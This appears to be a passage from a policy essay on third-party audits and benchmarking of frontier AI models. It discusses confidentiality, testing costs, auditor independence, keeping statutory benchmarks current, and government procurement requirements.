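Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or security details. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require on-site reviews and forbid auditors from copying documents or taking notes. Running a benchmark is less sensitive, because the tester needs only API access. The owner of a private test faces more risk than the developer, so a shared system would need a rule against keeping the test data, like the one ARC Prize has.

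In Li and colleagues' study, a run with GPT-6 Astra cost $1,260 in one scaffold. At that price, running 20 benchmarks five times each in two scaffolds would cost about $250,000, or 0.05% of the $500 million in revenue at which California starts to treat a developer as large. Staff would cost extra, and some tests are far more expensive, but a large developer could afford it. A small one might not, so compulsory tests should have a revenue threshold or a common fund.

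Time may be a bigger constraint than money, as it was in ARC Prize's test of Claude Opus 5. A developer that finishes its model days before the announcement would have to delay the announcement or mark some scores as pending.

An auditor that gives a developer bad news may lose next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, and would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. But developers would still choose the auditors for their yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

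They also want other ways to pay for audits. One possible model is New York's law, under which large developers will share the cost of the state's new AI office. If these developers paid for audits in the same way and the office assigned the auditors, no auditor would depend on pleasing a particular client.

A law that names a specific benchmark can keep a weak test in use. If a law had named SWE-bench Verified in 2024, developers might still have to report it. The 10²⁶ threshold shows how quickly a number in a statute can become outdated. Euro NCAP avoids this problem by revising its tests and marking ratings from different periods as not comparable. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed organizations would choose their own benchmarks, explain how they will keep them current, and lose their license if their methods become obsolete. The law can then specify what developers must disclose about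 a test and leave the choice of test to organizations that can update it.

None of these replies gives a developer with a mediocre model a reason to volunteer. Large customers could give it one by refusing to buy models without independent results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defense. Government contracts could also require a standard record for every benchmark score.
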